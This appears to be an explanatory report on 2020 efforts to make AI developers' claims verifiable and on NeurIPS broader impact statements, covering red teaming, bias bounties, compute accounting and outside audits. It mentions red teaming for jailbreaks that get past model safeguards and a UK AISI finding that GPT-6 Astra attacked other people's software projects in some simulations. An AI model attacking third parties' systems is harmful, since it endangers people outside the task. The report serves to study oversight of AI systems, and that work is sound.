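# Norms for responsible AI research in 2020: the report on verifiable claims and the NeurIPS broader impact statements

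## Why did AI researchers in 2020 want more than ethical principles?

Norms for responsible AI research are shared expectations about what people who build AI systems, or publish research on them, owe to the people the technology affects. Until about 2019 these norms existed mostly as written principles. In 2020 researchers tried two ways of making them more concrete. In April, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ten mechanisms to help outsiders check what AI developers say about their systems. These mechanisms are processes, systems or approaches that generate evidence about a developer's behaviour. The same year, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects and future societal consequences of the work.

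NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences, and an accepted paper there matters a good deal to a researcher's career. The organisers can therefore influence researchers' behaviour without a law. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) pointed out that under the broader impact statement rule, researchers had to reflect on the risks and benefits of their work to have it considered. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) notes that the conference also influences the field well beyond its annual meeting.

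### Principles before 2020

By 2020, AI researchers already had many sets of ethical principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them. Documents that shared a principle also differed on what it required. Those that called for transparency, for instance, wanted developers to disclose quite different things, such as source code, how they use data, the limitations of a system, or even investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

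Brundage and colleagues say that over 80 "AI organizations" have public principles. That is a generous reading of the count, which covers 84 documents from every kind of issuer. Companies wrote only 19 of them, and governmental agencies wrote 18.

The principles were not binding, whoever wrote them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, whose ethical principles closely resemble the AI guidelines. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, but software engineers in most countries don't need one, so the most a professional body can do is expel a member, who can keep working. Medicine also puts the patient's interests first and has long experience of turning principles into rules for particular cases. AI developers, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what a word like "fair" required, and two companies could both promise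 fairness while meaning incompatible things.

Evidence also suggested that written codes of ethics do little by themselves to change behaviour. Mittelstadt cites a study of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the main professional bodies in computing, which found that it had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Most of this research concerns other occupations, but AI companies had given no particular reason to expect a better result.

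Outsiders also could not see whether a company kept to its principles. This fed the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as a substitute for ethical conduct. MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019) cited Google's AI ethics board as the most acute example. The board could not veto projects, a couple of its members were controversial from the start, and Google dissolved it after a backlash.

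Few critics concluded that principles were worthless. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposed that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release. Brundage and colleagues similarly held that a developer who publishes a principle concedes that it is a fair test of the developer's behaviour. But people outside the company had no way to apply that test.

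### The report and its idea of a verifiable claim

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, helped to host the workshop, according to its *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020). The original subject was trust in AI development generally, but over a year of writing, the authors narrowed it to the claims that developers make and whether anyone can check them, partly because outside reviewers pressed them to.

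The report had fifty-nine authors from universities, policy institutes and companies, including some companies whose claims the mechanisms would test. Ten authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google. Except for the five lead authors, being named did not imply agreement with everything in the text. The authors acknowledged that women made up fewer than a third of the workshop's participants, and that people of colour and low-income communities were among the underrepresented groups.

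The report defines a verifiable claim as a statement that is falsifiable and whose likelihood people can judge using evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, given certain assumptions. A formal proof might establish that a program never divides by zero. It could not establish that a company evaluates the risks of its models before publishing them, but minutes, test records and interviews with staff could make that claim much more or much less probable. The report draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer, which sometimes fail, rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

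Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, described the problem as largely one of know-how. In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, an announcement from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he worked, he said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but that it had been unclear what they could concretely do. Mittelstadt's diagnosis is harsher. He argues that commercial incentives will override good intentions unless somebody can impose a penalty. This disagreement matters a great deal for what a toolbox of mechanisms can achieve, because developers who lack only the tools will use them, but those who gain from vagueness have reason not to.

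### Why competitors might want to be checked

By one argument, even a self-interested company could welcome being open to inspection. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective action problem, in which all would gain if everyone cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. Safety testing takes time and money. If the first company to market gains most, a company can get ahead by cutting its testing, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. They may all reach the market in much the same order as before, but with riskier products.

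Their model has two companies, each of which either develops responsibly or does not. The first company does better by being responsible when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

Here *p* is the first company's estimate of the probability that its rival is being responsible. The payoffs to the first company are *a* if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is. With invented payoffs of *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the condition becomes 4*p* > *p* + 2, so the company should be responsible only if *p* exceeds two thirds. If *p* is one half, it cuts corners, although both companies would be better off if neither did. Credible evidence about the rival's testing could raise *p* above two thirds without any change in the market or the law.

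Evidence is not always enough. If *c* rises to 5, cutting corners gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust would prevent it in a single round of the game. Repeated dealings could still help, because each company could retaliate later. Liability or regulation could also help by changing the payoffs. The model assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues conceded might not exist in AI. They also left open whether such a race would happen at all.

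### From a promise to a testable claim

The 2020 report opens with several questions, including one from a user who wants to translate sensitive documents by machine and cannot tell how well the service protects them. If the company says "we protect users' privacy", hardly any discovery would directly contradict that claim, because it does not specify what the company protects or from whom.

An appendix to the report describes a way to make such statements more precise. It is called the claims, arguments and evidence framework, and engineers use it in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, design records or past experience. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Anything the developer asserts without justification counts as an assumption,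 and readers can see that it is one.

For the translation service, the promise might break into two narrower claims, because a document can leak in more than one way. One concerns access: "We decrypt your text only inside a secure enclave, and we delete it within 24 hours." A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that other programs on the machine cannot read. The evidence in favour could include

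- source code that outside experts have inspected,
- a cryptographically signed message from the hardware confirming that it runs this same code, and
- deletion logs that an independent auditor has compared with what is on the disks.

The argument is that if the inspected code never releases readable text to staff, and the enclave runs that code, then staff cannot read the documents. A backup that still holds the text on the third day would count against the claim, as would a dummy document planted by the auditor that turned up in an employee's files. The argument also assumes that the enclave is isolated, and researchers have broken that isolation in some designs.

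The other claim concerns training. A model trained on customers' documents may memorise passages and later reproduce them for strangers. The company could say, "We train on your documents only with differential privacy, at this published setting." Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of statistical noise, which obscures any one person's contribution but preserves patterns across a group. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the idea with a survey in which each respondent flips a coin. Those who get heads answer honestly, and those who get tails flip again and give whichever answer the second flip dictates.

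The arithmetic shows why this claim can be checked. A person whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4, so a recorded "yes" shifts the odds about that person by only a factor of three. The surveyor can still estimate the total. If 40% of a large group say yes, the true share is about 2 × 0.40 − 0.50, or 30%. In a real system, a number called the privacy budget caps that factor. An auditor can inspect the training code to see whether it adds enough noise to meet the published budget. Testers can also plant made-up sentences in the training data and try to extract them from the finished model. If they succeed more often than the budget allows, the claim is false.

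Even a true claim of this kind can mislead. A customer may take "private" to mean that nobody can learn anything about them from the model. Differential privacy guarantees only that, up to the limit set by the privacy budget, nobody can tell whether their data was in the training set. A model trained on thousands of contracts could still reveal what firms in one trade usually agree to, and therefore something about a customer in that trade. The report notes this gap between the technical and everyday senses of privacy, and advises asking who can scrutinise a mechanism in practice. For differential privacy, only a fairly small group of specialists can.

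### The ten mechanisms and their limits

Brundage and colleagues sorted their proposals by the part of AI development that each one concerns.

| Area | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party audits | A coalition sets up a task force on how to conduct and fund them |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Developers probe their own systems as an attacker would, and share methods |
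| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pilot payments to outsiders who report problems |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers disclose more cases of harmful or unexpected behaviour |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies help set logging requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability | Developers and funders support research into how models work, to aid audits |
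| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers share and use tools measured against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | At least one laboratory accounts in detail for one project's computing power |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Governments fund computing power so that academics can check industry's claims |

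Most of these are proposals to study, pilot or extend something, and a developer could ignore all of them without penalty, just as it could ignore the principles they were meant to improve on. *Improving verifiability*, OpenAI's summary of the report, said only that the company would be looking to adopt several of them. The Partnership on AI said the mechanisms were insufficient without appropriate regulation.

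The report's conclusion gives three reasons why verifiable claims cannot by themselves make developers behave responsibly. One is that narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but the public tends to care about the general ones. A laboratory can show how a system scores on a particular safety measure much more easily than it can show that the system is safe.

Even a verifiable claim may go unchecked, because checking takes effort and consumers who say they value privacy often choose a product for its convenience or brand. The authors thought that consumers should not have to do the checking in any case.

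The remaining limit is that proving a claim false does not force anyone to put things right. Members of marginalised communities, who often bear the worst of the harm from AI, often lack the political power to resist a technology they think is against their interests. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" offered no mechanism of its own for this problem. It said that regulation would have to make developers produce evidence for important claims, restrict uses of AI where the safeguards were too weak, or give consumers a wider choice of products.

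## Did red teaming, bounties and computing grants make developers' claims easier to check?

Outsiders now test some of what developers say about their most capable models, but usually only when the developer gives them access. Much of this practice resembles what Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020, but evidence that their report inspired it is harder to find. The clearest personal connection is to a small contest that Twitter ran in 2021.

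### Red teaming

Developers often fail to anticipate how a system will go wrong by accident or be misused. In 2020, few of them had staff trained in threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) or adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make a model fail). The report proposed red teaming, in which people probe a system as an attacker would.

Brundage and colleagues also suggested a community of red teamers from different organisations, with each group specialising in some part of AI. Its members could study cases together and publish good practice. Smaller companies could share the cost of a team they could not afford alone. People who had seen many companies' systems would be well placed to notice a weakness the systems shared.

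The obstacle to collaboration was proprietary information, since anyone who probes a rival's system learns something about how it works. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had much to gain from pooling what they knew, but they competed fiercely. As a fallback, companies could share only what was not commercially sensitive. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also warned that collaboration could create a false sense of security if it led every team to work in the same way. Five teams using the same methods may all miss the same flaw, in which case their five clean reports provide little more assurance than one.

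Some later practice looks like the fallback. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how developers model the risk that AI will help with cyberattacks. It describes the use of existing frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and advises developers to state their assumptions, including how skilled an attacker would have to be. Brundage and colleagues had pointed to the same catalogue as a precedent for sharing, but it was already well known in computer security, so its appearance in both documents is weak evidence that the first influenced the second.

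Developers also do their own red teaming. OpenAI used automated red teaming to find "universal jailbreaks", ways of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many different requests, and then strengthened the safeguards against them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how hard the tests were, or whether a real attacker would try something else. Brundage and colleagues had similarly argued that a red team adds to trust in a company only if the company can show that the team's methods work.

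Outside testers can supply some of that evidence, and they do publish results unflattering to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software projects in some of its simulations, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. No real projects were at risk. However, testers can get an unreleased model, or a version without its safeguards, only from the developer, so the developer has a large say in who tests it.

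### Twitter's bias bounty

A bounty lets people the developer has not picked look for problems in its systems. In 2020, outsiders had little incentive to look for bias or safety problems in a company's AI systems and no formal way to report them, so they often took the problems they noticed to the press or social media. Software companies had already paid many millions of dollars to outsiders who reported security bugs. Brundage and colleagues took this as some evidence that people would report AI problems directly to companies if paid to do so.

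The comparison with security bugs is imperfect. A company can confirm and patch a flaw that lets a stranger read a password file. But when a model treats two groups of people differently, the company and the person reporting it may disagree about whether the difference is harmful, and there may be no known way to remove it. The authors therefore left several questions open, including how much to pay for reports of problems of different severity, who should judge the reports, and how soon to make them public. They thought a company might reasonably pay for a report of a problem it could not fix, because users benefit from knowing about it.

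The report on verifiable claims also warned that a badly specified bounty could give talented people an incentive to do work of little value, and that there might be too few bounty hunters for a lack of reported problems to be good evidence that few existed. A company could also advertise a bounty publicly but keep the submissions private. Without clear rules for handling those submissions, the programme would give outsiders little assurance.

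Twitter tried the idea in the summer of 2021 on the algorithm that cropped photos for previews. The algorithm predicted which part of a picture people would want to see first, and users had complained that it chose white faces over Black ones. Twitter's assessment confirmed that the algorithm did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021 the company began showing standard photos uncropped on its mobile timeline, according to its account in Machine Learning Times.

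Twitter held the contest after that change. From 30 July to 6 August, anyone could examine the code and submit an assessment of its biases for one of five prizes of between $500 and $3,500, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter (2021) published a scoring rubric in advance and named four judges. Entrants could use qualitative as well as quantitative methods, according to IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge*. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the company awarded $7,000 in total.

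Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won first prize for using beauty filters to show that the algorithm preferred younger, lighter and slimmer faces, according to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*. The third-place entry used memes with text in two languages to show that the algorithm favoured Latin script over Arabic. Another winner found a preference for emoji with light skin, 9to5Mac reported. The original complaint was about race, but within a week and for very little money, outsiders found several different kinds of bias. Twitter concluded that it could not solve such problems alone.

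The contest was an easy case, though. The prizes were fixed, so Twitter did not have to decide how much to pay for a given harm. Twitter had also already moved away from the algorithm, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), so a damaging discovery would not force it to change a product it depended on. And the entrants had the code, which a company that sells access to a closed model does not normally share.

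Ariel Herbert-Voss, one of the contest's judges, co-wrote the 2020 report, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led the contest with Jutta Williams, had commented on earlier versions of it. Both very likely knew of the proposal. But Twitter also had a public controversy to respond to and a familiar model in security bounties, so it might have held the contest even without the proposal.

Findings from safety bounties can be more dangerous to publish than Twitter's were. A company can reveal that an algorithm favors younger faces without helping anybody do harm, but a way around a model's safeguards could help an attacker until the company fixes it. Computer security researchers commonly give a company a limited period to respond before they go public, but the AI field had no comparable norm in 2020. A developer that pays for such findings therefore has a good reason to keep them secret for a while, and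 meanwhile the public has to rely on the developer's own account.

### Computing power or access?

Universities have much less computing power than the large AI companies. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to narrow the gap so that people with no financial interest in a system could check what its developer said about it. Academics could use the extra computing power in four ways:

- to train open alternatives to commercial systems,
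- to run copies of commercial models on their own machines, where they might find problems that remote testing misses,
- to have AI systems search automatically for failures in other AI systems, and
- to repeat a training run and see whether it needed as much computing power as the developer reported.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* favored public funding for academics' computing power over company donations, because donations depend on a company's commercial fortunes. It acknowledged that this money could not then be spent on other things, and that academics might become too dependent on one supplier. It also conceded that checking a model may take much less computing power than training it.

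That concession matters for closed models, because a researcher needs a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to run a copy locally. A bigger computing grant doesn't help if the developer won't release them. Remote testing can be cheap. When AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network, the median successful run cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that price the twelve runs would have cost roughly $2,000, which many university departments could afford. For this kind of test, they would find access and expertise harder to get than computing power. AISI used a version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, worked with a specialist security firm, and spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

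A research grant is unlikely to cover the cost of repeating a large model's training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Some of the Claude models used considerably less, but even a tenth of that sum would be an unusually large research grant.

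Even with enough money, an outsider could not repeat Anthropic's training run without its algorithms, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A university that used its own methods and needed three times as many operations would show only that its methods were less efficient.

### Why outsiders still can't check compute figures

Brundage and colleagues separately proposed a way to make figures like McCandlish's more useful. In 2020 AI researchers often published how much computing power, or compute, they used, but they had no standard way of counting it. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs different hardware from one on 64-bit numbers, and a single project may use both, on several kinds of chip. A project may also start from a model that somebody else trained, and it is unclear whether that earlier training should count.

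"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed a pilot that would measure one project's computing power in detail and show whether more precise accounting was feasible. If it was, an auditor could compare the compute a company reported for a project with the compute it had available. A large unexplained difference might reveal work the company had not disclosed. The report did not recommend requiring everyone to account for compute in such detail, because doing so would cost money and the results might make sense only to experts.

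The Anthropic disclosure shows how little outsiders can verify without something of this kind. McCandlish said that people outside the company had generally overestimated the compute behind its models, and that laboratories usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. On the same day Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published a chart tracking over time how well its models predicted text, in response to a similar chart from OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data".

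Readers had to work out what the compute figure covered. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that Anthropic had clarified on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Another participant tried to guess which Claude models were in the majority below 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure corrected the outside estimates, but Anthropic's word was the only evidence that the new figure was right.

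This has become a practical problem for regulation. When Anthropic backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, it described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for deciding which models to regulate. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and thought this reasonable. Under either threshold, whether a rule applies to a model can depend on a number that only its developer knows.

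Anthropic has made some progress towards the accounting that the 2020 report called for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute between activities. These figures are broader than an account of one project, but the company reported them itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors check such figures. Each company would log all its compute in GPU-hours, the time that its AI chips spend on each job, so that others could verify whether it has moved chips away from making AI more capable.

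Counting hours avoids having to define an operation, but a new chip does more in an hour than an old one, so auditors would still have to weight the hours. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat the basic version of their scheme, but they argue that further safeguards could keep the auditors' error to about 6%. Their proposal resembles the 2020 pilot but is much more ambitious, and they do not say they drew on it.

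### Third-party auditing and the "Critical" rating

Third-party auditors could deal with several of these problems at once. Auditors bound by confidentiality could see trade secrets that a company will not publish, and then report whether its public claims are accurate. They could also judge how good its red team was. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues described auditing as a possible "meta-mechanism", a way of checking the other mechanisms.

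The report on verifiable claims left open who should audit AI developers. The auditor might be an independent body with government powers to impose penalties, a group of agencies within government, or a private firm. A company might also audit itself and publish some of the results. Auditors would need funding, and the authors hoped that they would value their reputations enough to stay honest. One way to fund the work was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the required outcome, such as a level of safety, and private bodies compete to provide the detailed oversight. The authors wanted private auditing to add to government regulation, not replace it.

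In December 2026, AISI published test results that are a recent example of an outside body examining a specific claim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. OpenAI's published definition classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

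The test is mostly relevant to the second condition. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier simulated networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models.

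This is good evidence for the claim, though it comes from one simulated network that nobody was actively defending. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The evidence on the first condition is more mixed. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class. A model needs to meet only one condition, so Irregular's results don't contradict the rating.

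Companies and the public learned something from the AISI test that they could not have learned from OpenAI's announcement alone. But the rating is a claim about how dangerous the models are, and customers and the public also need to know whether the safeguards stop people from using the models' dangerous abilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. AISI has examined safeguards elsewhere, including in its evaluation of the earlier GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

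Timing also limits such tests. AISI examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before its release but published the results about two weeks after the release. A developer can also change a model between the test and the release. When AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, they warned that a later version might produce different results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned against reading their findings as a judgement on whether the system was safe or fit for release.

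A fuller audit would cover how a company behaves as well as what its models can do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it planned to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as its compute use. The plan comes close to the 2020 report's "meta-mechanism", except that Anthropic itself decides whether to let the auditors in.

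## What did NeurIPS require in 2020, and what did authors write?

Brundage and colleagues could only recommend that companies allow outside checks, but NeurIPS could require a broader impact statement with each submitted paper.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea came from a group of computing researchers who had met through the Association for Computing Machinery. In March 2018 they published a blog post about peer review, the process in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. In the post, archived as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), they complained that computing researchers routinely promised benefits to society in their papers and almost never mentioned the downsides. The group compared this to medical researchers writing about the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects.

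They proposed that reviewers require papers and grant applications to consider all "reasonable" effects on society, good and bad. Authors would have to do more than mention these effects in passing and would have to support their claims with research or reputable journalism. Someone proposing a blockchain system, for example, would have to discuss how much energy it used. As a generous starting rule, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

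Some research might do more harm than good even after its authors had thought about remedies. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant applications for such work, since taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They thought that conferences should still publish the papers, but that a researcher who kept choosing harmful projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure, much as a plagiarist does.

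They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology, and replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits. They also expected some authors to paste in stock phrases, but thought even this would be better than saying nothing.

### The terms of the rule

NeurIPS took up much of this two years later. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, quote the organisers' reason for the rule, which was that researchers now had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) told authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) set out the details:

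- Authors had to include the statement in the version that reviewers read, and again in the final version.
- The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, so nobody had to cut technical material to make room for it.
- Authors of very theoretical work, or of work too general to have a foreseeable application, could write that a statement was "not applicable".
- Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

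The organisers seem to have changed their minds about the first of these. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, had said that the statements would appear only in final versions, so that they would not reveal the authors' identities to reviewers. He also expected the norms for these statements to take several conferences to settle.

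NeurIPS gave little official guidance. It pointed authors to the 2018 proposal, a guide by outside researchers and one example, and suggested a few sentence openings, such as "this work may have some negative consequences because". The rule was also weaker than the proposal, in which Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist on a well-supported discussion. In its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), NeurIPS asked reviewers only to record whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, by choosing yes, no or partially.

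Other institutions already asked researchers about the effects of their work, but earlier and more narrowly. University ethics boards, which approve research on human subjects, consider the risks to those subjects before a study begins. Research funders also ask early, and about society at large, but mostly about benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly all authors about both benefits and harms to society, after the research was finished. An author who noticed a serious problem while writing the statement could no longer easily change the project.

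Prunkl and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent, an experiment in which applicants for a British nanoscience grant had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their work. Very few addressed environmental effects, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth.

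### The ethics review

The call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject even excellent research on ethical grounds if its methods, applications or data created or reinforced unfair bias, or if its primary purpose was to cause harm or injury. This test applied to the research itself, not to the broader impact statement.

To apply the test, NeurIPS created a separate ethics review, which worked as follows:

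1. Each technical reviewer answered yes or no to whether the paper raised ethical concerns, and gave a brief reason. The answer was not supposed to affect the paper's score.
2. The area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, decided whether the concern was justified.
3. If the paper also had strong technical reviews, it went to specialists from a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, who worked in fields such as AI policy and fairness.
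4. Before rejecting a paper, the organisers consulted its original reviewers and area chair as well as the ethics reviewers.

Thirteen papers reached the ethics reviewers. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, gave the results in a post that Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes at length. NeurIPS rejected four of the papers and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some of the seven had to remove problematic datasets. Others had to thoroughly rewrite their broader impact statements, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them, even though a poor statement alone could not get a paper rejected.

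NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions that year, according to the *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, an unofficial statistics site. The ethics reviewers saw about one in 730. That share is a poor measure of how common ethical problems were, because papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers, whatever the concern. Technical reviewers, most of whom had no training in ethics, also had to notice a problem first.

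The chairs called the ethics review a success and praised the quality of the assessments. But the post on Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, pointed out that nobody outside the process could tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. Biased data might be a legitimate reason to reject a paper, but a reviewer might also reject one because they disliked its research question.

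### What 1,898 papers contained

The fullest evidence on the statements comes from *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which extracted them from all 1,898 papers in the published proceedings. The researchers had no access to the statements in the roughly 7,500 rejected or withdrawn papers, and those statements may have been different.

Most statements were short. The mean length was 169 words, about one paragraph, and the median was 138. About 10% of papers opted out, meaning that the authors effectively declined to write a statement, usually by calling it not applicable. The rate varied greatly by subject:

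| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, since a proof about an algorithm's speed is further from practical use than a system that reads medical scans. Even in theory, three quarters of papers had some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could omit it. The short statements in computer vision are harder to explain, because the field's uses include surveillance. They averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in language processing after Ashurst and colleagues excluded one exceptionally long statement.

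The 10% figure depends on some judgement calls. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as an attempt to comply and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. Many were plain refusals, but 74 were ambiguous. For instance, some authors implied that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned a real-world use. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, for a total of 185. The rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the 74, and about 11% if they had counted all of them. The 60-word cut-off may hide more opt-outs, because an author who took 80 words to explain why the rule did not apply would count as having complied.

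Length is also a poor guide to quality, since padding makes a statement longer and the most important risk can be identified in a few words. Length doesn't necessarily show how much authors cared, either. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers whose authors all worked in China, but NeurIPS papers have to be in English, which some authors find harder to write.

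### Benefits and harms

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in the statements, excluding negated uses, to see whether authors discussed harms as much as benefits. Statements contained an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. They also averaged 1.3 words for strengths and 0.6 for limitations.

They called these counts a "crude proxy". An author can describe a benefit, such as helping doctors detect cancer, or a harm, such as helping the police track protesters, without using any word for "positive" or "negative". NeurIPS also suggested wording that contained the phrases "positive impact" and "negative consequences", so an author who copied it would add to both counts before saying anything about the research.

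Studies that read the statements give better evidence. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 and grouped their contents into themes, including which consequences authors discussed, how specific and certain they were, and what remedies they recommended. Ashurst and colleagues report that some authors left out negative effects, stated that there were none, or mentioned them only briefly. Others wrote only about the effects on their own technical field.

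Bias came up in 24% of the 300 statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) each came up in 10%, and effects on labour in 6%. The order of the first three could be due to chance, but labour came up much less often than any of them. Hecht and colleagues had put job losses from automation near the top of their list of harms, and had said these losses were obvious years in advance. Bias, robustness and privacy are technical research topics in machine learning, which may have made them easier to write about.

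Authors also interpreted the requirement differently. Some considered only effects in the next few months, some considered only effects that their paper would newly introduce, and some wrote about whether others could reproduce their results. These are all reasonable topics, but the variation makes the statements hard to compare.

### From two words to 4,337

The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3, had 4,337 words, more than thirty times the median. GPT-3 was a language model that could write fluent text and perform many tasks from a few examples.

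The GPT-3 authors acknowledged that language models had many beneficial uses but concentrated on the harms, in order to encourage work on them. They covered three subjects:

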